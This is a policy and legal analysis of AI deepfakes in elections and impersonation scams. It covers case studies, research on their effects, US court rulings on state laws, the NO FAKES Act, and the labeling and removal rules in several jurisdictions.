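Counts limited to viral items are small. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 pieces of viral AI content around the 2024 European elections, according to VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election*. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that researchers in Brazil found at least 40 between February and June 2026, before the official campaign began, and that detection tools often missed them.

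The best tally for the US midterm elections of November 2026 covers paid advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. Its 2026 counts grew quickly.

| Count | AI ads found | Estimated spending | Ads with no AI disclaimer | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
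| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 52% | 70% |
| To September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| To October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | over 70% | 81% |
| After the election | – | $187 million | – | 90% |

The May and September rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), and the final figures come from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

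The project found these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers, an advertising database and its own coders. It calls its tally an undercount because federal law doesn't require anyone to disclose AI use. Searching for disclaimers also makes labeled ads easier to find, so the true share of unlabeled ads is probably higher than the table shows.

However, the $187 million was not all spent on impersonation. It includes ads that used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a handshake, and the published totals don't separate those from ads that fabricated an opponent's words.

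### Four fakes and who exposed them

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of September 30, 2023, a recording appeared on Facebook in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, including by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka immediately called it a fake, as did Tódová's newspaper, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak politicians and media are supposed to keep silent about the campaign for its last 48 hours, which made the denial hard to spread. Facebook's rule against manipulated media covered video but not audio. The recording kept circulating, and Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about five percentage points.

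On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic party. After recipients complained, the state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. Investigators traced the calls through the phone companies that had carried them. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the audio, which took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

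The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone networks, fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, so it didn't need a law about deepfakes. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Kramer had argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognize it, and that he had wanted to warn the public about AI.

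In the last days before Ireland's presidential election of October 24, 2025, a Facebook video imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. Deepfakes of RTÉ journalists reported that the frontrunner, Catherine Connolly, had withdrawn, and a deepfake of Connolly confirmed it. Connolly said that she was still running, and Ireland's media regulator contacted Meta, which removed the video within hours. Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes.

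The Irish fake was unusually easy to disprove. Anyone could check RTÉ's site, and the candidate was campaigning in public. Šimečka had to prove that a private conversation never happened, which is much harder.

In 2026, opponents of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, published deepfakes of him that remained online. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico read aloud posts that the real Talarico had written. In June, a conservative nonprofit, Citizens for Sanity, released six more ads. In one, Talarico sings in a dress about transgender children, and in another he preaches in the street with a sign reading "God is nonbinary". Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, compared the ads with his record. The song makes him appear to favor changing the gender of all children,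 but he had said he opposed gender surgery for minors.

The ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, and most were still on the group's X profile on June 22. Texas bans political deepfakes only in the 30 days before an election, and the ads appeared more than four months before the election. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, later ran an ad with a fabricated Talarico monologue on God and gender. Talarico responded that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

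Nobody needed a detector to expose these ads, since Talarico knew what he had said and reporters could look it up. Technical evidence did help expose a related image, a picture the Texas governor posted of what looked like a female Talarico. A check with Google's Gemini indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it.

In the three earlier cases, somebody wanted the audience to mistake a fake for the real person. Some of the Texas ads are closer to cartoons, and a viewer who sees a Senate candidate sing in costume may well understand that. The March ad is harder to classify because the words were all Talarico's but the footage of him reading them was fake. Lawmakers have to decide which of these ads election laws should cover.

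### Why an effect on a result is hard to show

Suppose a fake reaches a tenth of all voters and one in fifty of them switches from the target to another candidate. The target loses 0.2 points of the vote, which could decide a very close race. Detecting a shift that small by comparing polls taken before and after the fake would require almost half a million respondents in each poll, and ordinary polls have about a thousand. Even polls that large could not separate the fake's effect from the effects of other events in the same days.

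Slovakia's election was not that close. If the recording cost Progressive Slovakia first place, about one in eight of its supporters must have switched to Smer within two days, or more than a fifth must have stayed home. That isn't impossible, but nobody has produced evidence of a shift that large. People who blame the recording often mention that exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but the gap between those polls and the result points to polling error. Exit polls question people who have already voted, so they would have captured any votes the recording had changed.

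New Hampshire election officials saw no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy*. High turnout is weak evidence, because turnout might have been slightly higher without the calls. The calls' limited reach is a better reason to doubt that they affected the result, since the state estimated between 5,000 and 25,000 calls and Biden won by more than 50,000 votes.

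Experiments can measure a fake's effect on individual viewers, which election results can't. Barari, Lucas and Munger presented Americans with a fabricated scandal about a politician as a deepfake video, as audio or as text. Nearly half believed the video, about the same share as for the other formats. In an earlier British experiment with 2,005 participants, a deepfake of Barack Obama left more viewers uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media (Vaccari and Chadwick, 2020). Both experiments tested people after a single viewing, with no campaign response, so they can't show how votes would change weeks later.

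Fakes may mainly reinforce what their audience already thinks. VICE says their effect in Europe was small because the people who saw the content mostly agreed with it. Daniel Schiff, who helped build the political deepfakes database, told PolitiFact that deepfakes in 2024 seemed quite effective at stirring partisan hostility and entrenching misleading impressions of candidates. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, expects that voters can absorb a false claim even from an ad they recognize as AI. If so, identifying the media as synthetic does not undo all the harm.

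Timing could make a fake more damaging than its average effect suggests. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (2026) found that deepfake activity around the 2024 US election peaked before key events, and that likes and comments rose in the same periods. People may have been paying more attention to politics then. Even so, a fake that appears just before a debate or vote leaves less time for a correction to reach the same audience.

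### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Politicians can also benefit from falsely claiming that real material is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris was AI-generated, although many people had filmed the same crowd. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such denials work. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real political scandal, then read an invented response from the politician involved. Some responses called the story fake and stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore, while others blamed the politician's opponents and urged supporters to rally.

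Both kinds of denial raised support for the politician when the scandal came as text. They worked better than an apology or silence, and they worked across party lines. They had little or no effect when the scandal came as video. The false claims didn't reduce general trust in the media.

The result for video is reassuring only if people continue to regard video as strong evidence. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing generated video was widely available. As such video becomes familiar, denying a video may start to work as well as denying a written report, although no experiment of this size has tested that. In a March 2026 Marist survey, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85% of Americans already expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

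A recording with several independent witnesses is harder to deny, as with the Harris crowd. A single leaked recording is the easiest kind to deny and also the easiest to fake.

### What the states have forbidden

At least 29 US states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures figure in FiftyPlusOne. Most of these laws require disclosure rather than ban the ads, according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. The laws that courts have examined and the Texas ban differ in whom they bind and for how long.

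| Law | What it restricts | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms had to block deceptive fakes of candidates | A judge struck it down in August 2025; the state appealed |
| California AB 2839 | Knowingly distributing deceptive election fakes with malice, from 120 days before an election and sometimes until 60 days after it | The same judge struck it down in August 2025; the state appealed |
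| Minnesota, 2023 | Knowingly sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election or party convention, in order to hurt a candidate or influence the vote | In force; no ruling yet on free speech |
| Montana | Using AI to misrepresent a candidate in campaign ads without a disclaimer | In September 2026 a judge barred enforcement against one committee and its ad coordinator |
| Texas | Political deepfakes within 30 days of an election | In force; a violation is a misdemeanor |

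The time limits reduce the burden on speech but do not cover early fakes. Citizens for Sanity released its June ads at least 134 days before the election, so even California's 120-day window would not have covered them.

### California's two defeats

Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr. Reagan", made a parody of a Harris campaign ad with an AI copy of her voice. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, wrote that manipulating a voice like that "should be illegal". Newsom signed AB 2839 on September 17, 2024, and Kohls sued the same day, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The satirical site Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and Elon Musk's X also challenged the state's laws.

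Judge John Mendez blocked California's AB 2839 on October 2, 2024. The order, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law that restricts speech by its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and uses the least restrictive means, and Mendez found that AB 2839 failed the second requirement. He left in force only the requirement to announce the alteration in audio-only messages.

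Mendez struck down the platform law, AB 2655, on August 5, 2025, for a different reason. Section 230, a federal statute, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Mendez ruled that it overrides the state law, as MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* explains. He therefore didn't need to rely on the First Amendment.

Later that month, Mendez (2025), in *Kohls v. Bonta*, struck down AB 2839. According to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers, he also found the law too vague, because California could not say whether Kohls's own video broke it and speakers had no workable standard for what counted as harm to an election. He held that no part of the law could survive on its own, so the audio rule he had spared in 2024 fell too. The state appealed on September 19, 2025, and by March 2026 both sides had filed their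 main briefs in the Ninth Circuit appeals court.

### Minnesota and Montana

Minnesota's ban has lasted longer, but mostly for procedural reasons. Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked for an order suspending it, and the Eighth Circuit appeals court refused on February 9, 2026. Her 16-month wait after the law passed undercut her claim to need urgent relief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional.

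X brought a separate suit. internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reports that the trial court paused X's constitutional claims until the appeals court ruled in the other case. FindLaw reports that in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino dismissed the Section 230 claim for lack of standing, because X had not shown the kind of injury that lets a court hear a claim before anyone enforces the law. The February ruling removed the reason for the pause, so X's free-speech claim can probably now go ahead.

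Montana's law requires a disclaimer on negative ads with AI content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). During the 2026 campaign, a political committee called Accountability in State Government planned AI-generated ads for legislative races. Complaints during the primary, and the state's response to them, gave the committee and its advertising coordinator, former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, reason to fear prosecution. On September 16, Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing the law against them, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. The ruling suggests that disclosure laws, which many states chose because they seemed safer than bans, may also be vulnerable in court.

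### The free-speech argument and the reply

US courts give political speech their strongest protection, and the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is false. Opponents of the deepfake laws therefore argue that the remedy for a false ad is a reply. They add that a politician harmed by a real lie can already sue for defamation, and that officials who decide what is "deceptive" will be tempted to go after their critics. Newsom's reaction to the Kohls parody gave them a good example. AB 2839 also required labels on satire (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*), which can spoil the joke.

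California replied that AB 2839 met strict scrutiny, that its exception for labeled parody was constitutional and that its terms were clear enough. The privacy group EPIC filed a brief supporting the state. Supporters of such laws argue that a deepfake is more like fabricated evidence than an opinion, so a reply is less effective against it than against an insult. AB 2839 also applied only to people who acted knowingly and with malice.

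Both sides can find support in the four cases. Replies worked quickly in Ireland and New Hampshire, which makes a ban look less necessary. In Slovakia a reply was hard to spread, though partly because another election rule imposed silence. The Texas ads are a problem for the states because the ones that misstated Talarico's position were also the most like satire. A rule broad enough to cover them would probably apply to Kohls as well.

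### Narrower rules

The penalty that worked best against the Biden robocall came from a telephone rule that covers both cloned and human voices. Such rules avoid most of the dispute over content, but they wouldn't apply to a video on Facebook.

California also has a disclosure law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to label ads that AI generated or substantially altered. It was not part of *Kohls v. Bonta* and remains on the books, but that doesn't show it would survive a challenge, and the Montana ruling shows that labeling requirements can fail too. A labeling requirement for a committee's own paid ads is easier to defend than one for comedians, because committees already have to name their sponsors.

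A ban on lies about how, when or whether to vote is easier to defend in court than a ban on "deceptive" content. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court remarked, though only in a footnote, that a state may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That category is far smaller, and officials can check the facts. It might cover a message like the Biden call, and perhaps a false report that a candidate has left the ballot. It would not cover an invented conversation about vote-buying or an invented monologue about God.

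Candidates have begun to hire lawyers over these fakes. In Wisconsin, the Democrat Rebecca Cooke sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter over deepfake ads, according to *Dem Candidate Sends “Cease and Desist” Order to Republican Over Deepfake Ads* (Walker, 2026). *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (CBS News, 2026) describes a lawsuit over a fake ad about a state senator. Both disputes became public in October, a month before the vote, and courts rarely finish a case in that time.

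## Likeness rights and legal action against impersonators

Candidates who sue over a fake usually run out of time before the vote. Other people can wait for a ruling, but they need a legal basis for suing over a copy of their face or voice. In the United States this has usually been the right of publicity, which state courts and legislatures developed long before voice cloning. Under California's judge-made version, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity without consent, gained an advantage from it and caused an injury.

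Likeness rights already covered some imitations before generative AI. When the singer Bette Midler declined to take part in a Ford commercial, the advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that Midler could sue, and a jury awarded her $400,000. But the ruling applied only to sellers who deliberately imitate the distinctive voice of a widely known professional singer. New York's statute also protects people who aren't famous, though only against uses in advertising or trade. These older rights may not help a school principal if someone fakes a recording to get the principal fired, because the faker has sold nothing.

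### What the NO FAKES Act would add

The main proposal for a national right is the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Marsha Blackburn. It would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or appearance, including noncommercial ones. The 2026 text is the bill's fourth version in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senators at a hearing on an earlier version worried mainly about artists' livelihoods and the abuse of children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*. This may explain why the bill is designed to protect the people copied rather than those deceived by the copies.

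The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. The person must either not have given the performance, or have given one whose fundamental character was materially altered. Portrait animation would qualify, as would most lip-sync over genuine footage. A human mimic's imitation would not, so a claim like Midler's would still have to rely on state law.

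Making a replica would not in itself violate the bill, which covers *public* display, distribution, transmission or communication. It therefore probably would not cover a clone that speaks to one accountant or one parent on a private call, including those used in the Arup conference and the calls in the alleged $129 million scheme. Blackburn has presented the bill as a tool against online scams, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). It could work against scam advertisements but would do very little about scam calls.

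Liability also depends on knowledge, and the minimum award depends on the defendant.

| Defendant | What the plaintiff must show about knowledge | Minimum award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual who publishes a replica | Knew that nobody had authorized it, or deliberately avoided knowing | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online service | The same | $25,000 per work |
| Platform that tried in good faith to follow the notice rules | Received a valid notice or court order, or deliberately avoided one | $25,000 per work |
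| Platform that did not try | The same | $5,000 per copy or display, up to $750,000 per work |

A plaintiff could instead claim actual losses plus the defendant's profits from the replica, if the total is higher. A platform that ignored the rules would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 displays of one clip.

Toolmakers would be liable only for products that are aimed at copying specifically identified people without permission or that have little other commercial use. An app sold for generating one singer's voice would meet this test. A general service that clones any voice from a short clip probably would not, even if some customers used it for fraud.

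### Notice and counter-notice

Platforms would have no general duty to look for replicas. The process would start with the person copied:

1. The right holder sends a written notice to the platform's registered agent. It identifies the person and the material, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and that no exclusion applies.
2. The platform removes the material as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. The bill sets no number of hours. Platforms for user uploads must also remove later uploads that match the file's digital fingerprint.
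3. The uploader can send a counter-notice with a notarized physical signature, an address and consent to the jurisdiction of a US court.
4. The platform may then restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the right holder has sued.

The fingerprint rule is weaker than it looks because platforms may choose the technique, including a cryptographic hash, which changes with any edit. A platform could therefore comply and still miss a copy with a new caption. The fake Mark Carney advertisements often reappeared with slight changes.

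Right holders could also have a court clerk issue a subpoena ordering a platform to identify the uploader. They would need only the notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration of the subpoena's purpose. The platform would have to hand over whatever identifying information it has, but a scammer may have given it a stolen name.

### Free speech and the bill's position in the Senate

The bill excludes replicas in news reporting, in documentaries that aren't presented as authentic recordings, and in genuine commentary, criticism, satire or parody. These exclusions don't apply to sexually explicit replicas. Labeling a clip as AI-generated would not be a defense, as it is under the election laws that allow labeled fakes.

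The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla had reservations about the obligations on platforms, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026). Senators hoped to fold the bill into a larger AI package, as Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported, but the package stalled.

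On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Cruz objected, although he had voted for the bill in committee. He asked whether it might cover the AI images that President Trump shares or satire from The Onion. Coons called the bill "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

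A piece in The Onion would probably fall under the satire exclusion, but a platform would have to make that judgment before any court did. The bill favors removal, because a platform that wrongly leaves a replica online risks at least $25,000, while there is no penalty for removing too much. A provision for reasonable mistakes limits a platform's liability to actual damages, but only for clips it believed were not replicas. That wouldn't help with Christopher Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris, which was plainly a replica and arguably satire.

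The sponsors' main reply is the counter-notice they added in 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The counter-notice helps a film studio more than an anonymous satirist, who would have to give a name and address that the platform then forwards to the person mocked. Because of the 14-day wait, a parody removed in the last two weeks of a campaign could also stay offline until after the vote.

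Someone such as a politician could use the same procedure to try to remove a genuine recording by claiming it is a replica, and the platform would have little way of checking. The bill sets a penalty of at least $25,000 for each knowingly false notice, and it counts a notice as knowingly false if the sender did not consider the exclusions in good faith. That penalty would deter most private people, but a well-funded campaign might be willing to pay it.

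Blackburn's office lists YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI among the bill's supporters, but not Meta or X. The bill would count as intellectual property law, and Section 230 doesn't protect platforms from claims under such laws, so they couldn't use the defense that defeated California's AB 2655.

### Tennessee, other states and Denmark

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was the first state law to extend likeness rights explicitly to simulated voices. It covers people who publish someone's voice or likeness knowing they have no authorization, and makers of tools whose primary purpose is to do this. As in the federal bill, a record company can sue for an artist under exclusive contract. Tennessee has no notice procedure for platforms, so a singer suing a platform there would have to argue about whether Section 230 shields it, as well as about the fake itself.

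California and Illinois also passed digital replica laws in 2024. One of the California laws makes certain contract terms unenforceable if they let a company replace a performer's work with a replica without describing the intended uses.

The NO FAKES Act would override state claims about replicas in expressive works, but not claims that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act would therefore survive. State laws on election-related and sexually explicit replicas would also survive, however recent. The override would most affect people in states that hadn't yet acted, because their legislatures would lose much of their power to pass stricter laws.

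Denmark proposed a similar right in June 2025, as an amendment to its copyright law. The draft would require consent before anyone publishes a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice, and the protection would last until 50 years after death. Parody and satire would be exempt. The government originally wanted the law to take effect on March 31, 2026. In October 2026, *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses* (McConvey, 2026) still described the country as moving to restrict such deepfakes, so there are no results to evaluate yet.

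### One scam advertisement

Suppose the NO FAKES Act is in force and a Facebook advertisement shows a fake of a well-known television doctor recommending a trading platform. A retired teacher in Ohio sees it and loses $40,000. The law gives the doctor and the teacher very different powers.

| Action | Doctor | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send a notice that obliges Facebook to act | Yes | No, only an ordinary report |
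| Get the clerk's subpoena for the advertiser's identity | Yes | No |
| Sue the advertiser | Yes, for the use of the likeness | Yes, for fraud |
| Sue Facebook under the bill | Yes, if it ignored a valid notice | No |

The doctor's notice might protect later viewers, but it comes too late to help the teacher. Even if the doctor obtains the advertiser's name, the sworn declaration limits use of the name to protecting rights under the bill. On a strict reading, the doctor couldn't give the name to the teacher for a fraud suit.

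Under the rule on profits, the doctor could claim the $40,000 that fraudsters stole from the teacher, because it counts as part of the advertiser's profits from the replica. A court would probably look for a way to avoid this result, and the teacher could file a competing claim, but the bill sets no order of priority between the two claims.

In practice, neither is likely to collect anything from the advertiser, who may be in another country and using a stolen identity. Both would therefore seek compensation from the platform, as people have already tried to do with Meta under existing law.

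Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta in California over scam advertisements that used his likeness. In June 2024, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case because Meta's own advertising tools might have helped to create the unlawful content. The same month, an appeals court ruled that Section 230 blocked negligence claims by users who had lost money to deceptive Facebook advertisements, but not their claims that Meta had broken its own promises to users. Both rulings let some claims continue without deciding whether Meta owed anyone money.

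English law has no general likeness right, so Martin Lewis, a British consumer finance journalist, sued Facebook for defamation in 2018 over scam advertisements that used his face. Facebook settled by giving £3 million to an anti-scam project and adding a button for reporting such advertisements. The settlement did not repay the people the advertisements had deceived, and by July 2023 a deepfake of Lewis promoting an investment was circulating on Facebook.

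### Suits by voice actors

Likeness rights have worked better for voice actors, who can sue identifiable companies with money to pay damages. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded scripts for anonymous clients on the freelance marketplace Fiverr. They say the clients promised to use the recordings only for academic research or for testing radio scripts. The clients were working for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, which paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. The actors later recognized their own voices in Lovo's catalog under invented names.

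In July 2025 Paul Oetken, a federal judge in New York, let the plaintiffs' claims under New York's likeness statute, consumer protection law and contract law go ahead, but dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. Copyright protects a particular recording but not the sound of a person's voice, so it doesn't cover a clone that speaks new words. This gap is a good argument for a separate likeness right. The NO FAKES Act would require a signed license with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses, and a vague promise about research would not meet that standard.

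Two audiobook narrators sued another voice company, ElevenLabs, in 2024, and the parties settled. Settlements may pay plaintiffs well, but they give later plaintiffs no ruling to cite. The ELVIS Act doesn't seem to have produced a reported judgment against an impersonator yet either.

These disputes have little to do with impersonation fraud, because the companies wanted pleasant voices for narration and their customers mostly didn't care whose they were. A suit can make a commercial service check that it has consent, which keeps some tools from casual fraudsters, but it doesn't affect a cloning model that someone runs at home.

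### Laws that work for the person deceived

Since April 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against deceptive impersonation has prohibited posing as a government agency or business, or as one of its officers, including executives and employees. The rule lets the FTC, which protects consumers, ask a federal court for civil penalties and refunds for victims. The refunds matter because in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers.

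The FTC's impersonation rule covers someone who poses as a company's finance director, with or without a voice clone. It does not cover someone who poses as the victim's daughter, because she is neither a business nor a government agency. In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals and to suppliers who know or have reason to know that their products will be used for impersonation. Enforcement of even the adopted rule depends on the agency's capacity. The FTC brought five cases in the rule's first year, including one against student-loan firms that claimed a link to the Department of Education, while Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024.

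Telephone law can let people who receive calls with AI-generated voices sue the caller. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that these voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 statute on automated calls. Recipients who did not consent can sue for $500 or more per call, but they must first find the caller.

Prosecutors can charge impersonators with wire fraud without relying on a likeness right, and US law adds a mandatory two years in prison for using another person's identity in such a crime. In 2023, the Supreme Court narrowed the identity offense to cases where the misuse of identity is central to the crime, which fits impersonation well. In January 2024, a fake recording of a Maryland high school principal making racist remarks spread online. Investigators traced it to the school's athletic director, who later accepted a plea deal without admitting guilt and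 received four months in jail for disrupting school operations.

Police sometimes arrest offenders abroad, as they did in the $129 million case. Hong Kong police also arrested 27 people in October 2024 over an alleged romance fraud that used face swaps on video calls and took about $46 million. But investigations across several countries are expensive, and few agencies would open one for the teacher's $40,000.

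### What better fakes change

More realistic fakes don't weaken a likeness claim, and under the NO FAKES Act they would slightly strengthen it, because a crude face swap might not meet the Act's "highly realistic" standard. Better fakes do make it harder to prove from the clip alone that it is synthetic, but a plaintiff can still testify about what they did and didn't say, and a company's own records may show what its system generated. Lovo sold its voices as synthetic, so its dispute with the actors was mainly over consent.

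Cheaper generation makes these laws harder to enforce. When a fraud group can produce a thousand versions of an advertisement, the right holder must find and report each one that fingerprint matching misses. Each version also adds to the damages, but that deters only defendants with assets to lose. Open-source generators let fraudsters clone voices on their own computers, which leaves no voice-cloning company to sue or subpoena. Courts can then reach only the businesses that distribute the fake and those that transfer the money.

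## Laws that require labels and removal

AI toolmakers and platforms have offices and revenue, so a regulator can reach them far more easily than it can reach an impersonator. Some laws require these companies to tell people that media are synthetic. Others require platforms to remove certain material soon after someone reports it.

| Law | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
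| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Makers of generative systems | Add machine-readable marks and offer a way to detect them | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Businesses and other professional users | Label deepfakes so that people notice | August 2, 2026 | The same |
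| California AI Transparency Act | Generators with over 1 million monthly users, then large platforms and model-hosting sites | Hidden marks and a free detector; platforms must show and keep provenance data | August 2, 2026 for generators, January 1, 2027 for platforms and hosts | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| China's labeling measures | Generation services, platforms, app stores and users | Visible labels plus a hidden record in the file | September 1, 2025 | Set by other Chinese laws |
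| India's amended IT rules | Generation tools and platforms | Labels, embedded provenance data and fast removal | February 20, 2026 | Loss of legal immunity for users' posts |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms that carry users' posts | Remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | May 19, 2026 | Up to $53,088 per violation |

### Europe's two starting dates

Both duties in Article 50 were due to start on August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that softened the duty on toolmakers. The law firm Lewis Silkin's post *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that generators already on the market got until December 2 to comply, while newer ones got no extension.

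Professional users got no extension. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), they must give a deepfake a label that people can notice without any special tool, so the toolmaker's hidden watermark is not enough. Obvious satire or art needs only a label that doesn't spoil the work. For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts in the table.

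The guidelines leave out two groups that matter for impersonation. Platforms that only carry other people's fakes are "strongly encouraged" to keep marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it. They therefore don't break the law by stripping out signed records, as all eight platforms did in the Washington Post's test. A person who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it either. Regular economic gain makes the activity professional, so a fraud ring would have to label its fakes, but a volunteer who fakes an opposing candidate's voice at home probably would not.

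Article 50 applies to open-source generators that are complete systems. It does not cover a model released on its own, so the duty to mark output falls on whoever builds the model into a product. If someone downloads a model and writes their own software to run it, there may be no supplier with a duty to mark the output.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply. Toolmakers that sign it agree to mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. They also agree to keep any metadata marks on files that users feed into their tools. IPTC interprets the signed-metadata requirement as effectively requiring C2PA, since no other technology meets it.

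Signatories must offer free detection and, by February 2, 2027, make their detectors work together so that fact-checkers don't have to try each company's tool in turn. An earlier draft required a watermark that anyone could read. According to the law firm Freshfields, the final text makes that one of several options. Toolmakers that don't sign must prove in some other way that their marks are good enough.

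### Platforms' duties in California, China and India

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) originally covered only toolmakers and was due to take effect in January 2026. The California Legislature then postponed it to August and added platforms. Toolmakers must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and let users add a visible one. If they learn that a licensee has disabled the marking in their generator, they must revoke the license within 96 hours.

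From January 2027, platforms with more than 2 million monthly users must look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. This addresses the failure the audits found most often. From 2028, camera makers must offer signing on new devices. According to National Law Review, the phases cover companies that generate, host or distribute AI content, a wider range than Europe's rules cover.

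China has required platforms to check uploads for AI-generated content since September 2025. A platform first reads the file's metadata, and if it finds a hidden record that AI made the content, it labels the content as synthetic. If there is no record but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly synthetic. If there is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform finds other traces of generation, it labels the content as suspected to be synthetic. The graded wording is sensible because the last case relies on passive detection, which is sometimes wrong.

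A Chinese generation service may omit the visible label if a user asks it to and accepts responsibility for labeling. The service must then keep a log for at least six months, and the hidden record stays in the file. The measures also forbid people from maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so.

India's rules require a prominent label and, where technically feasible, permanent provenance data. The government dropped a draft requirement that the label cover 10% of an image. Large platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer.

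India also shortened its removal deadlines. Platforms have three hours to act on a court or government order, down from 36. They have two hours, down from 24, to act on a person's complaint about an intimate image or electronic impersonation, including artificially altered pictures. The two-hour rule is the only removal duty in the table that a person can use against a nonsexual fake of themselves. However, the complaint must come from the person shown or someone acting for them, so the investor who lost money to the fake has no more power here than under the NO FAKES Act. Two hours is also little time to check whether a recording is genuine, and the rules don't penalize a platform that removes a real one by mistake.

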